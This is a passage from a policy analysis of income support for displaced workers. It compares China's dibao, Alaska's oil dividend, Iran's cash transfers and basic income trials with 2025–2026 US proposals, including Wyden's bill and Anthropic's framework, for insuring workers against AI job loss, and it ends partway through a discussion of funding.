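Many laid-off workers protested over unpaid wages, pensions and job losses. Solinger argues that the government expanded the dibao mainly to calm them. In 1995 the minister responsible for the first trials named the legitimacy of the government and the Communist Party as one of three reasons for the policy. An official who had run the programme in Shaanxi province for ten years told Solinger in 2011 that its purpose was to cover laid-off workers. Ravallion and Chen also trace the programme's origins partly to fear of instability.

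This is good evidence of what the government hoped to achieve, but it doesn't show that the dibao stopped the protests. None of these studies compares protests in similar cities with more and less generous payments. The protests may also have subsided because the largest wave of layoffs ended, some workers found other jobs or reached retirement age, and the authorities used surveillance and coercion against people they considered a threat.

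The number of urban recipients peaked at 23.5 million in 2009 and fell to 8.6 million by 2019. Officials said this was because laid-off workers had begun to receive pensions or someone in the household had found work. Solinger doubts this, given how many firms had failed to pay into pension funds. She cites a 2013–2015 survey of 16,000 households in five provinces, which found that new pensions could not fully explain the decline. In her view, the government lost interest in these workers once they stopped protesting, and from about 2009 it increasingly excluded people who were able to work.

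Rising incomes must also have lifted some families above the limit. But the limit rose much more slowly than wages, falling from about 20% of the average wage in 1998 to about 8% in 2011 (the two figures cover slightly different groups of workers). A family therefore had to be much poorer compared with its neighbours to qualify for help.

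## Payments to everyone: Alaska, Iran and the cash trials

China's dibao missed most of the city residents who were poor enough to qualify for it. A universal payment avoids this problem because officials don't have to decide who is poor. Alaska has sent one to its residents every year since 1982, and Iran began paying nearly everyone in 2010. Both schemes still exist in some form, but their payments have lost much of their value.

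Neither is a full basic income, meaning a regular, unconditional payment to everyone that is enough to live on. No country has permanently introduced one, according to the survey *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026). The Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, has probably come closest. In November 2025 it began paying resident citizens about $200 every three months from a trust fund, but that is far too little to live on.

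### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska's legislators quickly spent the state's first large oil windfall, nearly $900 million. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put a quarter of certain revenues, mainly from oil, into a permanent fund. The state can spend the fund's investment earnings but not its principal. By September 2025 the fund held $83 billion, according to Bohrer (2025), in *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*. That is about $112,000 for each resident.

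The state uses some of the earnings to pay an equal annual dividend to everyone who qualifies. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for at least a year. Children get their own dividend, and so do refugees and foreigners with permanent residence. Most people in prison for serious crimes get nothing. In 2024 the state paid the dividend to 84% of its population, judging by the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

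A formula in state law sets the total paid in dividends at roughly a tenth of what the fund has earned over the past five years. The fund invests in a wide range of assets, so the formula doesn't depend much on the current price of oil or on how many Alaskans have jobs. Dividends have ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022, when the payment included help with energy bills. Someone who received every dividend from 1982 to 2024 would have collected $52,831, or about $1,230 a year.

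### Whether Alaskans worked less

Almost all Alaskans receive the dividend, so researchers can't compare recipients with similar Alaskans who don't. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) instead compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that this average matched Alaska's employment and its mix of industries, ages and education before the dividend began. Any gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of the dividend's effect. To check whether such a gap could arise by chance, they repeated the calculation for every other state as if it had introduced a dividend.

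The share of Alaskans in work was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic state, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, a rise of 17%. That rise could reflect people cutting their hours, people taking part-time jobs instead of staying out of work, or both, and the data can't separate these effects.

Earlier research on lottery winners implies that the extra money alone should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which need more staff as a result. Jones and Marinescu calculate from other studies that this spending should have raised employment by about 1.0 point, leaving a net fall of 0.7. They found what they describe as suggestive evidence that people worked less in industries that sell outside the state, which gain little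 from local spending, and that work in industries that sell to Alaskans barely changed.

We can't infer from this result what a much larger payment would do. The average family received about $3,900 a year, which is too little for most people to stop working. The money also came from an oil fund. If a government taxed wages to pay for the dividend, the tax itself might discourage work.

### The fight over its size

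For more than three decades the state paid what the formula required. In 2016, with the state budget deep in deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. One current and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment had allowed the legislature to set the dividend permanently by law. The state supreme court rejected this argument in 2017, according to Justia's summary of *Wielechowski v. Alaska*. The court ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", infonews.ca reported.

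Since 2018 legislators have also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services. The dividend formula is still in the law, but they no longer follow it. The table compares the dividend under the formula with the amount Alaskans received.

| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,000 | $1,022 |
| 2023 | About $3,800 | $1,312 |
| 2025 | About $3,800 | $1,000 |
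| 2026 | About $3,650 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs |

Politicians still campaign for the full amount. Governor Mike Dunleavy highlighted the large 2022 dividend when he ran for re-election and asked for about $3,800 the next year, then signed a budget with about a third of that, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year's PFD is a budget-balancing $1,304. Is this the new normal?*

His proposal for 2026 would have cost $2.4 billion and used more than half of the state's budget reserve. The House voted for a dividend of $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000. The compromise set it at $1,200 and gave schools another $144 million, as Sabbatini reported in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. The school money would have added a little over $200 to each dividend, so voters with children at school had reason to want both the funding and a larger dividend.

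The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and US prices have more than tripled since. Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever. No legislature has abolished the dividend, but a family that counted on the full formula amount in 2025 received about a quarter of it.

### Iran's payments to nearly everyone

Iran had long kept bread and fuel cheap through subsidies, which benefited rich families most because they used more energy. In December 2010 the government raised these prices to between two and nine times their old level, and began paying people cash to make up for it. The payment was 455,000 rials a month for each person, including children, or about $45 according to *Social protection in Iran* (Haji Hosseini and Bilo, 2022).

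Iran's government had planned to pay only the poorest households but could not make a means test work, so 73 million people, about 90% of the population, received the payments in 2011, at a cost of over 6% of GDP. The payments equalled 28% of median household income per person, according to *Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018). *Poverty reduction efforts in Iran* (Economic Research Forum, 2018) estimates that the payments cut the poverty rate from 22.5% to 10.6%.

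Many Iranians, including the president at the time, Hassan Rouhani, believed that the money made poor people lazy. Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested this in two ways, described in the IGC's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* They compared the roughly 30% of households that registered too late for the first three months of payments with households that had received the money from the start. They also compared households for which the payment was a large share of income with those for which it was small. The payment was worth about 44% of income to the poorest fifth and 3% to the richest, after allowing for higher energy bills.

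Neither comparison showed that people worked less. Women and self-employed people worked somewhat more, perhaps because they could pay for childcare or transport, or expand a business. These results are more informative about large payments than the Alaskan study, but three months is a short time to change jobs or leave one. Longer comparisons are harder to interpret because international sanctions severely damaged Iran's economy in 2012.

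### How inflation cut the payment

The government had set the payment in rials with no link to prices. Prices more than doubled over the next five years, and by 2015–16 the payment bought about half as much as in 2011–12. Its effect on poverty fell from 11.3 percentage points to 6.4. The rural poverty rate rose from 20.6% to 31.1%.

By 2021 the payment was worth about $1.50 a month. The exchange rate probably exaggerates the loss, because the rial lost more value against the dollar than against Iranian goods, but the payment could no longer support anyone. The government raised the payment in May 2022, when it also removed food subsidies. The poorest 30% of people then received about $14 a month and the next 60% about $10. The richest tenth received nothing, so the scheme was no longer universal, even officially.

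Inflation took away most of the payment's value without any politician having to vote for a cut, but governments found it much harder to cut the payment openly. An attempt to exclude the richest 30% failed for political reasons. Rouhani's budget for 2018 proposed to end the programme, but parliament overruled him, and the proposal may have helped to set off urban protests. In April 2025 the government was again planning to remove recipients, about 18 million of them, according to Iran International.

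In January 2026, during mass protests over the economy, Iran replaced $10 billion a year of import subsidies with credit that people could spend on certain goods, Fortune (2026) reported. Each person was to get 10 million rials a month, 22 times the original cash payment but worth only about $7. The average salary was around $200 a month (Arab News' *Iranians to receive monthly payment amid economic woes, protests*). By February the same credit was worth $6.25 (bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches second phase of electronic ration card scheme* (2026)). In October the government was preparing larger food coupons (Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026)).

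Growiec and colleagues argue that a basic income should rise automatically with total income or capital, since a fixed sum soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. Iran had no such rule, and inflation eroded the payment's value. Alaska had one, but its legislators could override it with an ordinary budget vote. An automatic rule therefore protects recipients only if legislators can't easily override it.

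### The basic income trials

Trials can test larger payments than Alaska's without the price rises that accompanied Iran's. Researchers usually choose recipients at random and compare them with similar people who get little or nothing. The table shows four of the most important trials.

| Trial | Recipients | Monthly payment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | €560 | 2 years |
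| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes | $1,000 | 3 years |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21–40 living alone | €1,200 | 3 years |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages | About $22 | 12 years |

In Finland the payment replaced a basic unemployment benefit of about the same size. Recipients no longer had to look for work, and they kept the money if they found a job. According to Kela, the agency that ran the trial, recipients worked no more than other unemployed people in the first year. In the year to October 2018 they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. But the government tightened the rules for other unemployed people in January 2018, so the basic income may not explain the whole difference. Recipients also reported being more satisfied with their lives, though fewer than a third of them answered the survey.

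The American recipients got $1,000 a month on top of their other income, while a comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. OpenResearch, a non-profit, ran the study, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to pay for it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reported that recipients were about two percentage points less likely to be in work than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower. With the payments, they were still about $10,000 a year better off, but there was no clear sign that the money helped them find better jobs.

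In Germany, researchers led by the economic institute DIW Berlin reported in 2025 that recipients worked about 40 hours a week, as much as the comparison group, but saved more and were more satisfied with their lives. The trial had only 122 recipients, so a fall in employment as small as the American one would have meant only two or three fewer people in work, too few to detect.

The Kenyan trial comes closest to a lasting universal payment because it covers whole villages for 12 years. After about two years, Banerjee, Faye and colleagues found that people had not worked less overall, but many had moved from paid jobs into self-employment. Those villages were very poor and the money came from foreign donors, so the results are weak evidence of how payments would affect office workers whose taxes might have to fund them.

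Together, the trials make it unlikely that a modest basic income would cause large numbers of people to stop working. They also suggest it wouldn't do much to help people find work.

### What a temporary trial can't show

People respond differently to temporary payments than to permanent ones. A 30-year-old has good reason not to give up a career for a three-year payment, but might do so for a permanent one. A temporary payment could also reduce work more than a permanent one, since people may take time off to study or look after children while the money lasts. Short trials could therefore understate or overstate how much people would cut their work in the long run.

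Paying a few people in a large city also has almost no effect on wages, rents or local spending, but if everyone received $1,000 a month, employers might have to offer more for unpleasant jobs, and landlords might raise rents. Jones and Marinescu make a similar point about studies of lottery winners, who are a small share of the population. The American experiments of the 1970s included an entire town, but they generally lasted only three to five years.

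Participants did not pay for the trials through higher taxes, and the organisers had committed the money in advance. A national scheme would need legislators to fund it every year, and Alaska's promise failed at that step. None of these trials tested a payment while AI was displacing large numbers of workers. If jobs are scarce, a person's decision not to work is less likely to leave a vacancy unfilled, but recipients may need to live on the payment for years.

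### The case for paying everyone after mass displacement

The main advantage of a universal payment is that it reaches people whom insurance and means-tested assistance leave out. New graduates, freelancers and people whose partner still works would all receive the full amount.

If everyone received a payment, officials would not need to decide whether AI had caused a particular job loss. The payment would also reach people who would have been hired if not for AI, even though nobody could identify them.

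A payment to everyone could also arrive quickly. American states had to process millions of new claims in the spring of 2020, and many people waited weeks for money. A government that already paid everyone would have no new claims to process, though Alaska still requires an application every year. Setting up such a scheme during a crisis would be slower. Iran had months to prepare, yet nearly a third of households missed the first payments.

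Recipients would also keep the payment when they found work. Under the Speenhamland scales and the official rules of the dibao, a person who earned more could lose support equal to the extra earnings. The Finnish results suggest that removing this penalty does not by itself move many people into work, but makes low-paid and irregular jobs more worthwhile for those who take them.

### The case against, and the replies

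Cost is the most obvious objection. Sending $1,000 a month to every adult in the United States would cost more than $3 trillion a year, and much of the money would go to people who still have good jobs. As supporters point out, the government could lower the net cost by recovering money from the well-off through income tax. But it would still have to raise the tax, and people who lost more from the increase than they gained from the payments would notice.

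Another way to save money is to exclude the rich. The Economic Research Forum recommended that Iran stop paying the top 40% of people and give their share to the bottom 40%. Because the two groups are the same size, this would double the poorer group's payment and restore roughly the value lost to inflation. But excluding the rich would bring back the errors of means testing. Haji Hosseini and Bilo describe research that found Iran's newer rules could classify families as affluent because large medical bills had passed through their bank accounts.

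For displaced professionals, the most important objection to a flat payment is that it replaces little of a high wage. For the office worker on $130,000 a year, $12,000 would replace 9% of the wage, and Alaska's $1,200 would replace less than 1%. Unlike insurance, which starts paying when the wage stops, a universal payment doesn't rise when someone loses their job, so this worker's income would fall from $142,000 a year, including the payment, to $12,000.

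The comparison changes if the worker stays unemployed for a long time. The table shows how long $1,000 a month would take to add up to more than the same worker could draw from state unemployment insurance.

| State | Most the worker could draw from insurance | Months for $1,000 a month to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | $3,300 | 3.3 |
| California | $11,700 | 11.7 |
| Texas | $15,730 | 15.7 |
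| New York | $22,594 | 22.6 |
| Washington | $29,952 | 30.0 |

Insurance helps a displaced worker more than the flat payment does in the first year or so, when the worker may still be paying a mortgage based on the old salary. By the end of that period the insurance has long since run out, while a universal payment continues for as long as legislators fund it. Florida is the exception, because its insurance is so low that the flat payment overtakes it within four months.

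Supporters of a universal payment can answer that it need not replace insurance. A government could add earnings-related insurance on top, much as Germany pays child benefit alongside unemployment benefit. But the government would have to pay for both, and a graduate with no work record would still have only the flat sum to live on.

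## Plans to insure workers against AI job loss, 2025–2026

A universal payment reaches people whom insurance leaves out, but it replaces little of a professional salary. Most of the main American plans of 2025 and 2026 start from unemployment insurance and add support for people it doesn't cover. They differ on whom to add and whether the cause of the job loss should matter.

Two hypothetical people illustrate the differences. One is a 24-year-old graduate who has spent nine months looking for a first job. The other is a 50-year-old analyst in Florida who lost a $130,000-a-year job when the employer reorganised the department. The firm had started to use AI, but nobody can prove that AI caused the job loss. Under current rules, the graduate gets no unemployment insurance, and the analyst can receive at most $3,300 in total.

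Many of the bills on AI and jobs before Congress would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has proposed a much broader change to income support.

### Senator Wyden's minimum benefits

The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Wyden published on 23 October, would set new minimum standards for state benefits by January 2028. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly benefit would be at least 75% of the worker's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage.

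The table compares these standards with Florida's present benefits. It assumes steady earnings and an average wage in the state of $1,350 a week.

| Old weekly wage | Weekly benefit now | Share of wage | Minimum under the bill | Share of wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 | 50% | $375 | 75% |
| $1,000 | $275 | 28% | $750 | 75% |
| $1,350 | $275 | 20% | $900 | 67% |
| $2,500 | $275 | 11% | $900 | 36% |

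The analyst, on the bottom row, could draw $23,400 over 26 weeks instead of $3,300, but would still lose almost two-thirds of their old income. Anyone who earned more than about 89% of the state's average wage would reach the minimum cap, so a state that did only what the law required would pay the analyst the same as someone on average pay.

Like the Social Security Act of 1935, the bill would use a federal tax credit to get states to comply. Employers would keep the credit only if their state met the standards. Without it, an employer would owe $420 a year for each worker instead of $42, so few states would refuse. But states would have to pay for higher regular benefits, and most already have too little in reserve.

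The bill would also change how earnings from a few hours of work affect benefits. A person entitled to $900 a week could earn $300 and still receive the full benefit. If the state then cut the benefit by a dollar for each further dollar earned, total income would stay at $1,200 until earnings reached $900. At that point the bill no longer guarantees any benefit, so total income could fall to $900. States could soften this drop, but under the bill's minimum terms a person could still lose income by working more hours.

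### Extra weeks and support while retraining

Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. It is unclear whether this includes the regular 26 weeks. CBS News describes the change as a doubling to 52, which suggests it does. But at the highest unemployment levels, Wyden's 2025 bill would have paid up to 52 weeks on top of the regular benefit. Blake also cites a report that people who retrain could receive income support for up to two years. That would fit 26 regular weeks, 52 extra weeks and another 26 for retraining, so it seems more likely that the 52 weeks are in addition to the regular 26.

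In the 2025 bill, Wyden also sought to fix the triggers for Extended Benefits. Under the Senate text, extra weeks would begin in a state when its own unemployment rate, or the national rate, averaged at least 5.5% over three months. They would also begin in every state if the national three-month average rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year, for example from 4.0% to 4.5%. The federal government would pay the whole cost, which would remove states' main reason for refusing the more sensitive triggers.

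These rules would work much better than the present ones in an ordinary recession. Extra weeks of benefits would also no longer stop because unemployment had been high for several years, since the 5.5% test does not compare unemployment with past levels. But hiring could still decline slowly for a long time without triggering extra weeks. If unemployment rose from 4.0% by 0.3 points a year, it would take five years to reach 5.5%, and the rise in any one year would be too small to set off the other trigger.

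Only one part of the 2026 bill, Transition Wages, is reserved for people displaced by AI. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes up to 26 more weeks of support for displaced workers while they retrain, and a pilot scheme to help some of them with tuition. To qualify, the analyst might have to show that AI caused the job loss, as workers displaced by trade once had to show that imports caused theirs. But the regular benefit and the other extra weeks would not depend on the cause, so an analyst who failed the test would lose only Transition Wages.

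### The graduate's allowance

The 24-year-old would depend on another part of the bill, a jobseeker's allowance for people whom regular insurance doesn't cover. The Senate Finance Committee (2023) described an earlier version of the reform, in which the allowance was $250 a week and open to self-employed people and those entering the labour force. The new bill may set a different amount.

An allowance of $250 a week would give a graduate who stayed unemployed for a year $13,000, slightly more than the $12,000 from a universal payment of $1,000 a month. It would cost far less because only people without work would receive it. About 4.7 million unemployed Americans now draw no state benefit, and paying all of them for a full year would cost roughly $61 billion, compared with more than $3 trillion for the universal payment. The cost could be higher because some people who have given up looking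 for work would start again to qualify, or lower if the rules excluded people who had quit their jobs.

If Florida kept its present maximum benefit of $275 a week, an allowance this size would give a graduate who had never worked nearly as much as the analyst. Wyden's minimum standards avoid this by raising regular benefits at the same time. If Congress passed the allowance alone, workers in states with low benefits might reasonably object that their work record earned them little extra.

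### Where the bill stands

The bill has four sponsors, all Democrats. They include Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader. The National Employment Law Project, the Economic Security Project and Employ America have endorsed it. The committee calls it draft legislation, and the published text has no bill number.

When Wyden published his bill, Republicans controlled both the Senate and the committee that would have to approve it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Harris, 2026, *The First 10 Things Congress Should Do for Working Families*). Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Wyden would have to reintroduce his. Its chances have improved, but President Trump could veto it, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes if opponents are determined to block them. Some of the bill's spending might avoid the 60-vote requirement through the special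 procedure for budget bills, but rules for state schemes would be harder to pass that way.

### Insurance for AI displacement alone

Others want to create a new programme. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argued that the Social Security Act was written for a different era and that legislators should modernise social insurance before mass layoffs start. The economist Robert Litan has since written a costed plan for the Brookings Institution, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. He and Lori Kletzer had already proposed wage insurance for displaced workers in 2001.

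Whether a plan like this is affordable depends mainly on whom it counts as displaced by AI. Suppose it pays $900 a week and 500,000 people draw it at any time. It would then cost about $23 billion a year. (These figures are illustrative, not Litan's.) If officials can't separate AI from other causes of job loss, and Congress opens the plan to everyone who has been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the number of recipients rises to about 1.9 million and the annual cost to about $90 billion. A narrow definition costs less but is more likely to exclude the analyst.

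*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes a narrow programme and a broad one. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second, a digital dividend, would pay everyone a small amount of cash, financed by a tax on the digital sector. If AI causes only a short rise in unemployment, the insurance would provide most of the support and encourage people to move to other jobs. If jobs become permanently scarce, the government could increase the dividend until it provides a substantial income.

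This is a sensible response to not knowing which shock will come. A small payment would let the government build recipient lists and a payment system before it needed them, which Iran had little time to do. Marinescu also argues that the usual worry that generous support discourages work matters less when jobs are scarce.

The insurance half has two weaknesses. It covers only job losses attributed to AI, so the analyst could fail to qualify, and the graduate, who has not lost a job, would not qualify. It also lengthens benefits that are low in many states without raising them. Another 26 weeks at Florida's maximum would give the analyst $7,150, less than three weeks of the old salary.

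The digital dividend would reach both of them without any test, but a small one would not help either much. Paying every American adult even $1,000 a year would cost more than $250 billion. Raising the dividend would require either a new vote or an automatic rule that legislators chose to follow, and Alaska's legislators stopped following theirs once they wanted the money for other things.

### Anthropic's plan for different levels of unemployment

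Anthropic chooses its proposals by how bad unemployment gets. The table gives the main ones.

| US unemployment | Proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for more Americans; wage insurance; training grants; tax credits for firms that keep workers and move them to new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance with an automatic trigger; help for hard-hit industries; monthly payments for basic needs |
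| Above past peaks | Even longer benefits that move towards one flat rate; larger wage insurance; possibly a universal basic income or a public fund invested in AI |

The investment accounts would build on those the federal government already opens for newborns. Anthropic wants to extend them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, let people spend the money on retraining or moving, and perhaps fund the accounts with shares in AI companies. The company accepts that the accounts would do little for people displaced soon. An account opened with $1,000 and growing at 5% a year would hold $1,276 after five years, about half a week of the analyst's old salary.

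Wage insurance would help the analyst more, because displaced workers qualify by taking a lower-paid job and do not have to prove that AI was responsible. Its value would depend on its limits, since under the old trade programme an analyst who moved to a job at $90,000 would have received nothing.

The most important proposal for graduates is Anthropic's plan for a monthly payment to cover basic needs. It would go to displaced workers who had exhausted their insurance and to people entering the labour market who could document a long, unsuccessful job search. Few American plans address new entrants so directly. Recipients who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care and child care, would get more.

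But Anthropic ties this payment to unemployment of about 10%, a level the United States has reached since the Second World War only in 1982–83, for one month in 2009 and for several months in 2020. At November's rate of 4.0%, the graduate could expect help with training and perhaps an investment account, but no income. If AI keeps young people out of work without raising total unemployment much, the payment might never start. Anthropic also wants governments to watch other signs, including wages, underemployment and labour force participation, but it doesn't say how far these should move before the payments begin.

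Waiting is also impractical, because Congress would have to create the payment and the states would have to build systems for it well before unemployment reached 10%. Anthropic recognises this for unemployment insurance, whose computer systems it wants the government to modernise now. During the pandemic, states struggled to launch a new programme while handling a flood of claims.

At the highest level of unemployment, Anthropic would gradually stop linking benefits to previous wages. It argues that wage-linked benefits become harder to justify, on grounds of fairness and cost, when displacement lasts for years. The argument is reasonable, but Germany's Hartz IV reform did something similar and angered people with long contribution records. Raising the flat rate before ending the link to wages might reduce such anger, though it would cost more.

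Anthropic sells the technology that could displace workers, so it has an interest in policies that let companies keep deploying AI while governments support the people affected. Parts of its framework go against that interest. Anthropic offers to pay a fair share of the cost, lists taxes on AI use as one possible source of money, and supports rules to slow displacement once unemployment reaches about 10%, provided they apply to every firm. However, it does not commit to any particular tax, and its promises are vaguest for the most severe shock, when the money would matter most.

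### Counting the jobs that AI takes

Any programme that responds to AI job losses would work better with good figures on those losses. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies report to the Department of Labor every quarter on their AI-related layoffs and the posts they had decided not to fill because of AI. Anthropic also supports reporting requirements for AI developers and for firms that use AI, and proposes a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble.

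Counting unfilled posts could reveal part of the decline in hiring that layoff figures miss, but it would leave out new posts that a growing firm would have created without AI. The count would also depend on each firm's own account of why it left posts unfilled, and a firm might exaggerate its numbers to impress investors with its use of AI.

Such figures can show whether a problem is growing, and perhaps trigger wider support, but they are much less suitable for deciding individual claims. If the analyst's benefit depended on whether the former employer had ticked a box for AI, two people with identical careers could receive very different support.

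### Singapore and Britain

Singapore had no permanent unemployment benefit until April 2025, when it launched SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support. The scheme pays up to S$6,000 over six months, from S$1,500 in the first month down to S$750 in each of the last three. Because the payments shrink, recipients get the most money when they most need it and have more reason to accept a job as time passes. Recipients must also take part in activities such as job applications, career coaching or training.

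Neither of the two Americans would have qualified for Singapore's scheme under the rules at its launch. The graduate hadn't worked the required six months in the past year, and the analyst earned more than the limit, an average of S$5,000 a month. Eligibility doesn't depend on whether technology caused the job loss. The scheme is cheap because Singapore designed it for workers on lower and middle incomes, but it would do little for the office workers most exposed to AI.

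Britain has been moving cautiously back towards contributory benefits. In March 2025 the government proposed to merge its contributory benefits for unemployed people and for those too ill to work into one time-limited benefit called Unemployment Insurance. It would pay about £140 a week without a means test, well above the existing contributory jobseeker's benefit. The analyst would qualify whatever the cause of the layoff, but would receive only about £7,300 over a full year. Like the 1911 scheme, it would pay workers the same amount whatever their old wage.

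A graduate with no contributions would get nothing from it and would have to rely on Universal Credit, which is means-tested. The government is planning other help for young people. In November 2026 it backed the main principles of former health secretary Alan Milburn's review of the roughly one million people aged 16 to 24 who are not working, studying or training. According to EconoTimes' *UK Backs Core Milburn Reforms, Sets Out Welfare Plans in Stages* (2026), a change planned for April would shorten the wait before eligible Universal Credit claimants can use a jobs guarantee, and full plans are due in a White Paper in 2027. Unlike an allowance, a guaranteed job could give the graduate the experience employers want, but it helps only if employers are still hiring graduates like them afterwards.

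### Should there be a separate AI programme?

The main objection to a separate AI programme is that it would depend on a weak general system of unemployment insurance. Extending unemployment benefits helps little where those benefits are low, and does not help people who never qualified for them. A new programme would also need its own forms, investigators and appeals, and the state agencies that would probably run it struggled with their existing work in 2020.

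The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for better support after a job loss "for any reason". Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a major upgrade of unemployment insurance as the first step in repairing the safety net, and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* takes a similar position. Ordinary unemployment insurance does not require proof that AI caused a job loss, so the analyst's missing proof would no longer matter.

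Leibenluft's point about fairness also applies, since the analyst could receive two years of support while a shop worker whose employer went bankrupt gets 12 weeks. The best defence of special treatment is political. Americans might agree to compensate the victims of a technology that makes others rich, even if they would not pay for more generous benefits in general. But trade assistance began with a similar bargain and closed when that bargain broke down.

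Another objection is that the government shouldn't expand support at all. Unemployment is low, AI has not caused mass job loss, and longer benefits can make people slower to return to work. When states ended the pandemic benefits early, more people did return to work, but the effect was small compared with the income people lost. A trigger would also limit the longest benefits to times when jobs are hard to find. Low unemployment is a good reason not to offer two years of benefits now, but it doesn't justify delaying the law and the computer systems, because Congress has repeatedly had to improvise when a recession arrived. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* similarly argues that uncertainty over the size of the AI shock is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

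The objection is stronger against long retraining. Nobody knows which office jobs will still exist in two years, and the earnings gains from trade assistance disappeared by the tenth year. A 50-year-old analyst might do better with wage insurance and a quick return to work than with a degree in a field where AI could also displace workers.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that trade unions run a new system of unemployment benefits and retraining. Hertel-Fernandez thinks better benefits alone would leave workers with too little influence over how firms use AI. A union-run system would also put jobless workers in contact with unions, so they could organise. British unions ran unemployment funds before 1911, and Danish and Swedish unions still have close links with such funds. Unions may know more than a state agency about which skills employers want. But American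 unions have few members in many of the office occupations most exposed to AI, and Republican legislators would have an obvious reason to oppose a benefit that strengthened unions.

General reform also has limits. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that widespread displacement would require other policies too. Unemployment insurance without a jobseeker's allowance still gives the graduate nothing. Even the longest support in Wyden's bill would end after about two years, when the analyst would be 52 and 15 years from a full public pension.

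## Paying for benefits when wages shrink

Most unemployment funds raise their money from payroll, which AI could shrink by reducing the number of jobs. People who kept their jobs might also have to accept lower pay because AI could do the same work, but the basic break-even formula allows only for the loss of jobs.

### A smaller payroll to draw on

Suppose the wages of people still in work fall by a share d, while benefits remain a fraction of the old wage. The break-even contribution rate becomes

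c = r × q × u / ((1 − u) × (1 − d))

Paying half-wage benefits to everyone who is unemployed, at 20% unemployment, requires a contribution rate of 12.5% if wages hold steady and 15.6% if they fall by a fifth. A worker whose pay drops from $1,000 a week to $800 would then owe $125 in contributions, if employers paid none of the cost, and keep $675. An unemployed neighbour who used to earn $1,000 would get $500. The income gap between workers and the unemployed would be much smaller than before, and workers might well resent that.

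The higher rate would be temporary. People who lost their jobs later would receive benefits based on the new, lower wages, so the rate would gradually return to 12.5%. But their benefit would be only $400. Linking benefits to past wages protects a fund against a long fall in pay by passing the loss on to claimants.

When workers lose income, others in the economy may gain it. In a simple example, workers receive $60 of every $100 of national income and owners of capital receive $40. AI then raises total income to $110, but a fifth of workers lose their jobs and the rest take a pay cut of a fifth. Wages fall to $38.40 and capital income rises to $71.60. The benefits cost $6, which is 15.6% of wages, 8.4% of capital income or 5.5% of all income. The country can afford the benefits more easily than before, but a fund that taxes only payroll can't draw on the $71.60 that goes to capital.

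### What each kind of support would cost

The table compares the yearly cost of three schemes in the United States, using rounded figures of 170 million people in the labour force, 270 million adults and an average wage of $75,000. The insurance scheme pays every unemployed person half the average wage for the whole year. The means-tested scheme pays $1,000 a month to half of the unemployed and excludes the rest because of their savings or a partner's income. The universal payment gives every adult $1,000 a month. The costs leave out administration, savings on existing benefits and any effect on how much people work.

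| Scheme | Cost at 10% unemployment | Share of payroll | Cost at 25% unemployment | Share of payroll | Share if wages also fall by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wage insurance | $638 billion | 5.6% | $1,594 billion | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Means-tested floor | $102 billion | 0.9% | $255 billion | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Universal payment | $3,240 billion | 28.2% | $3,240 billion | 33.9% | 42.4% |

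The insurance would cost less than the universal payment until about half the labour force was out of work, even though it pays each unemployed person three times as much. At 25% unemployment, only 42.5 million of the 270 million people receiving the universal payment would be unemployed.

The means-tested floor is cheap because it goes to half as many people as the insurance and pays each a third as much. Its cost could rise faster than the table suggests, because more couples would have both partners out of work and so qualify. If two-thirds of the unemployed qualified at 25% unemployment, it would cost $340 billion.

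### Borrowing

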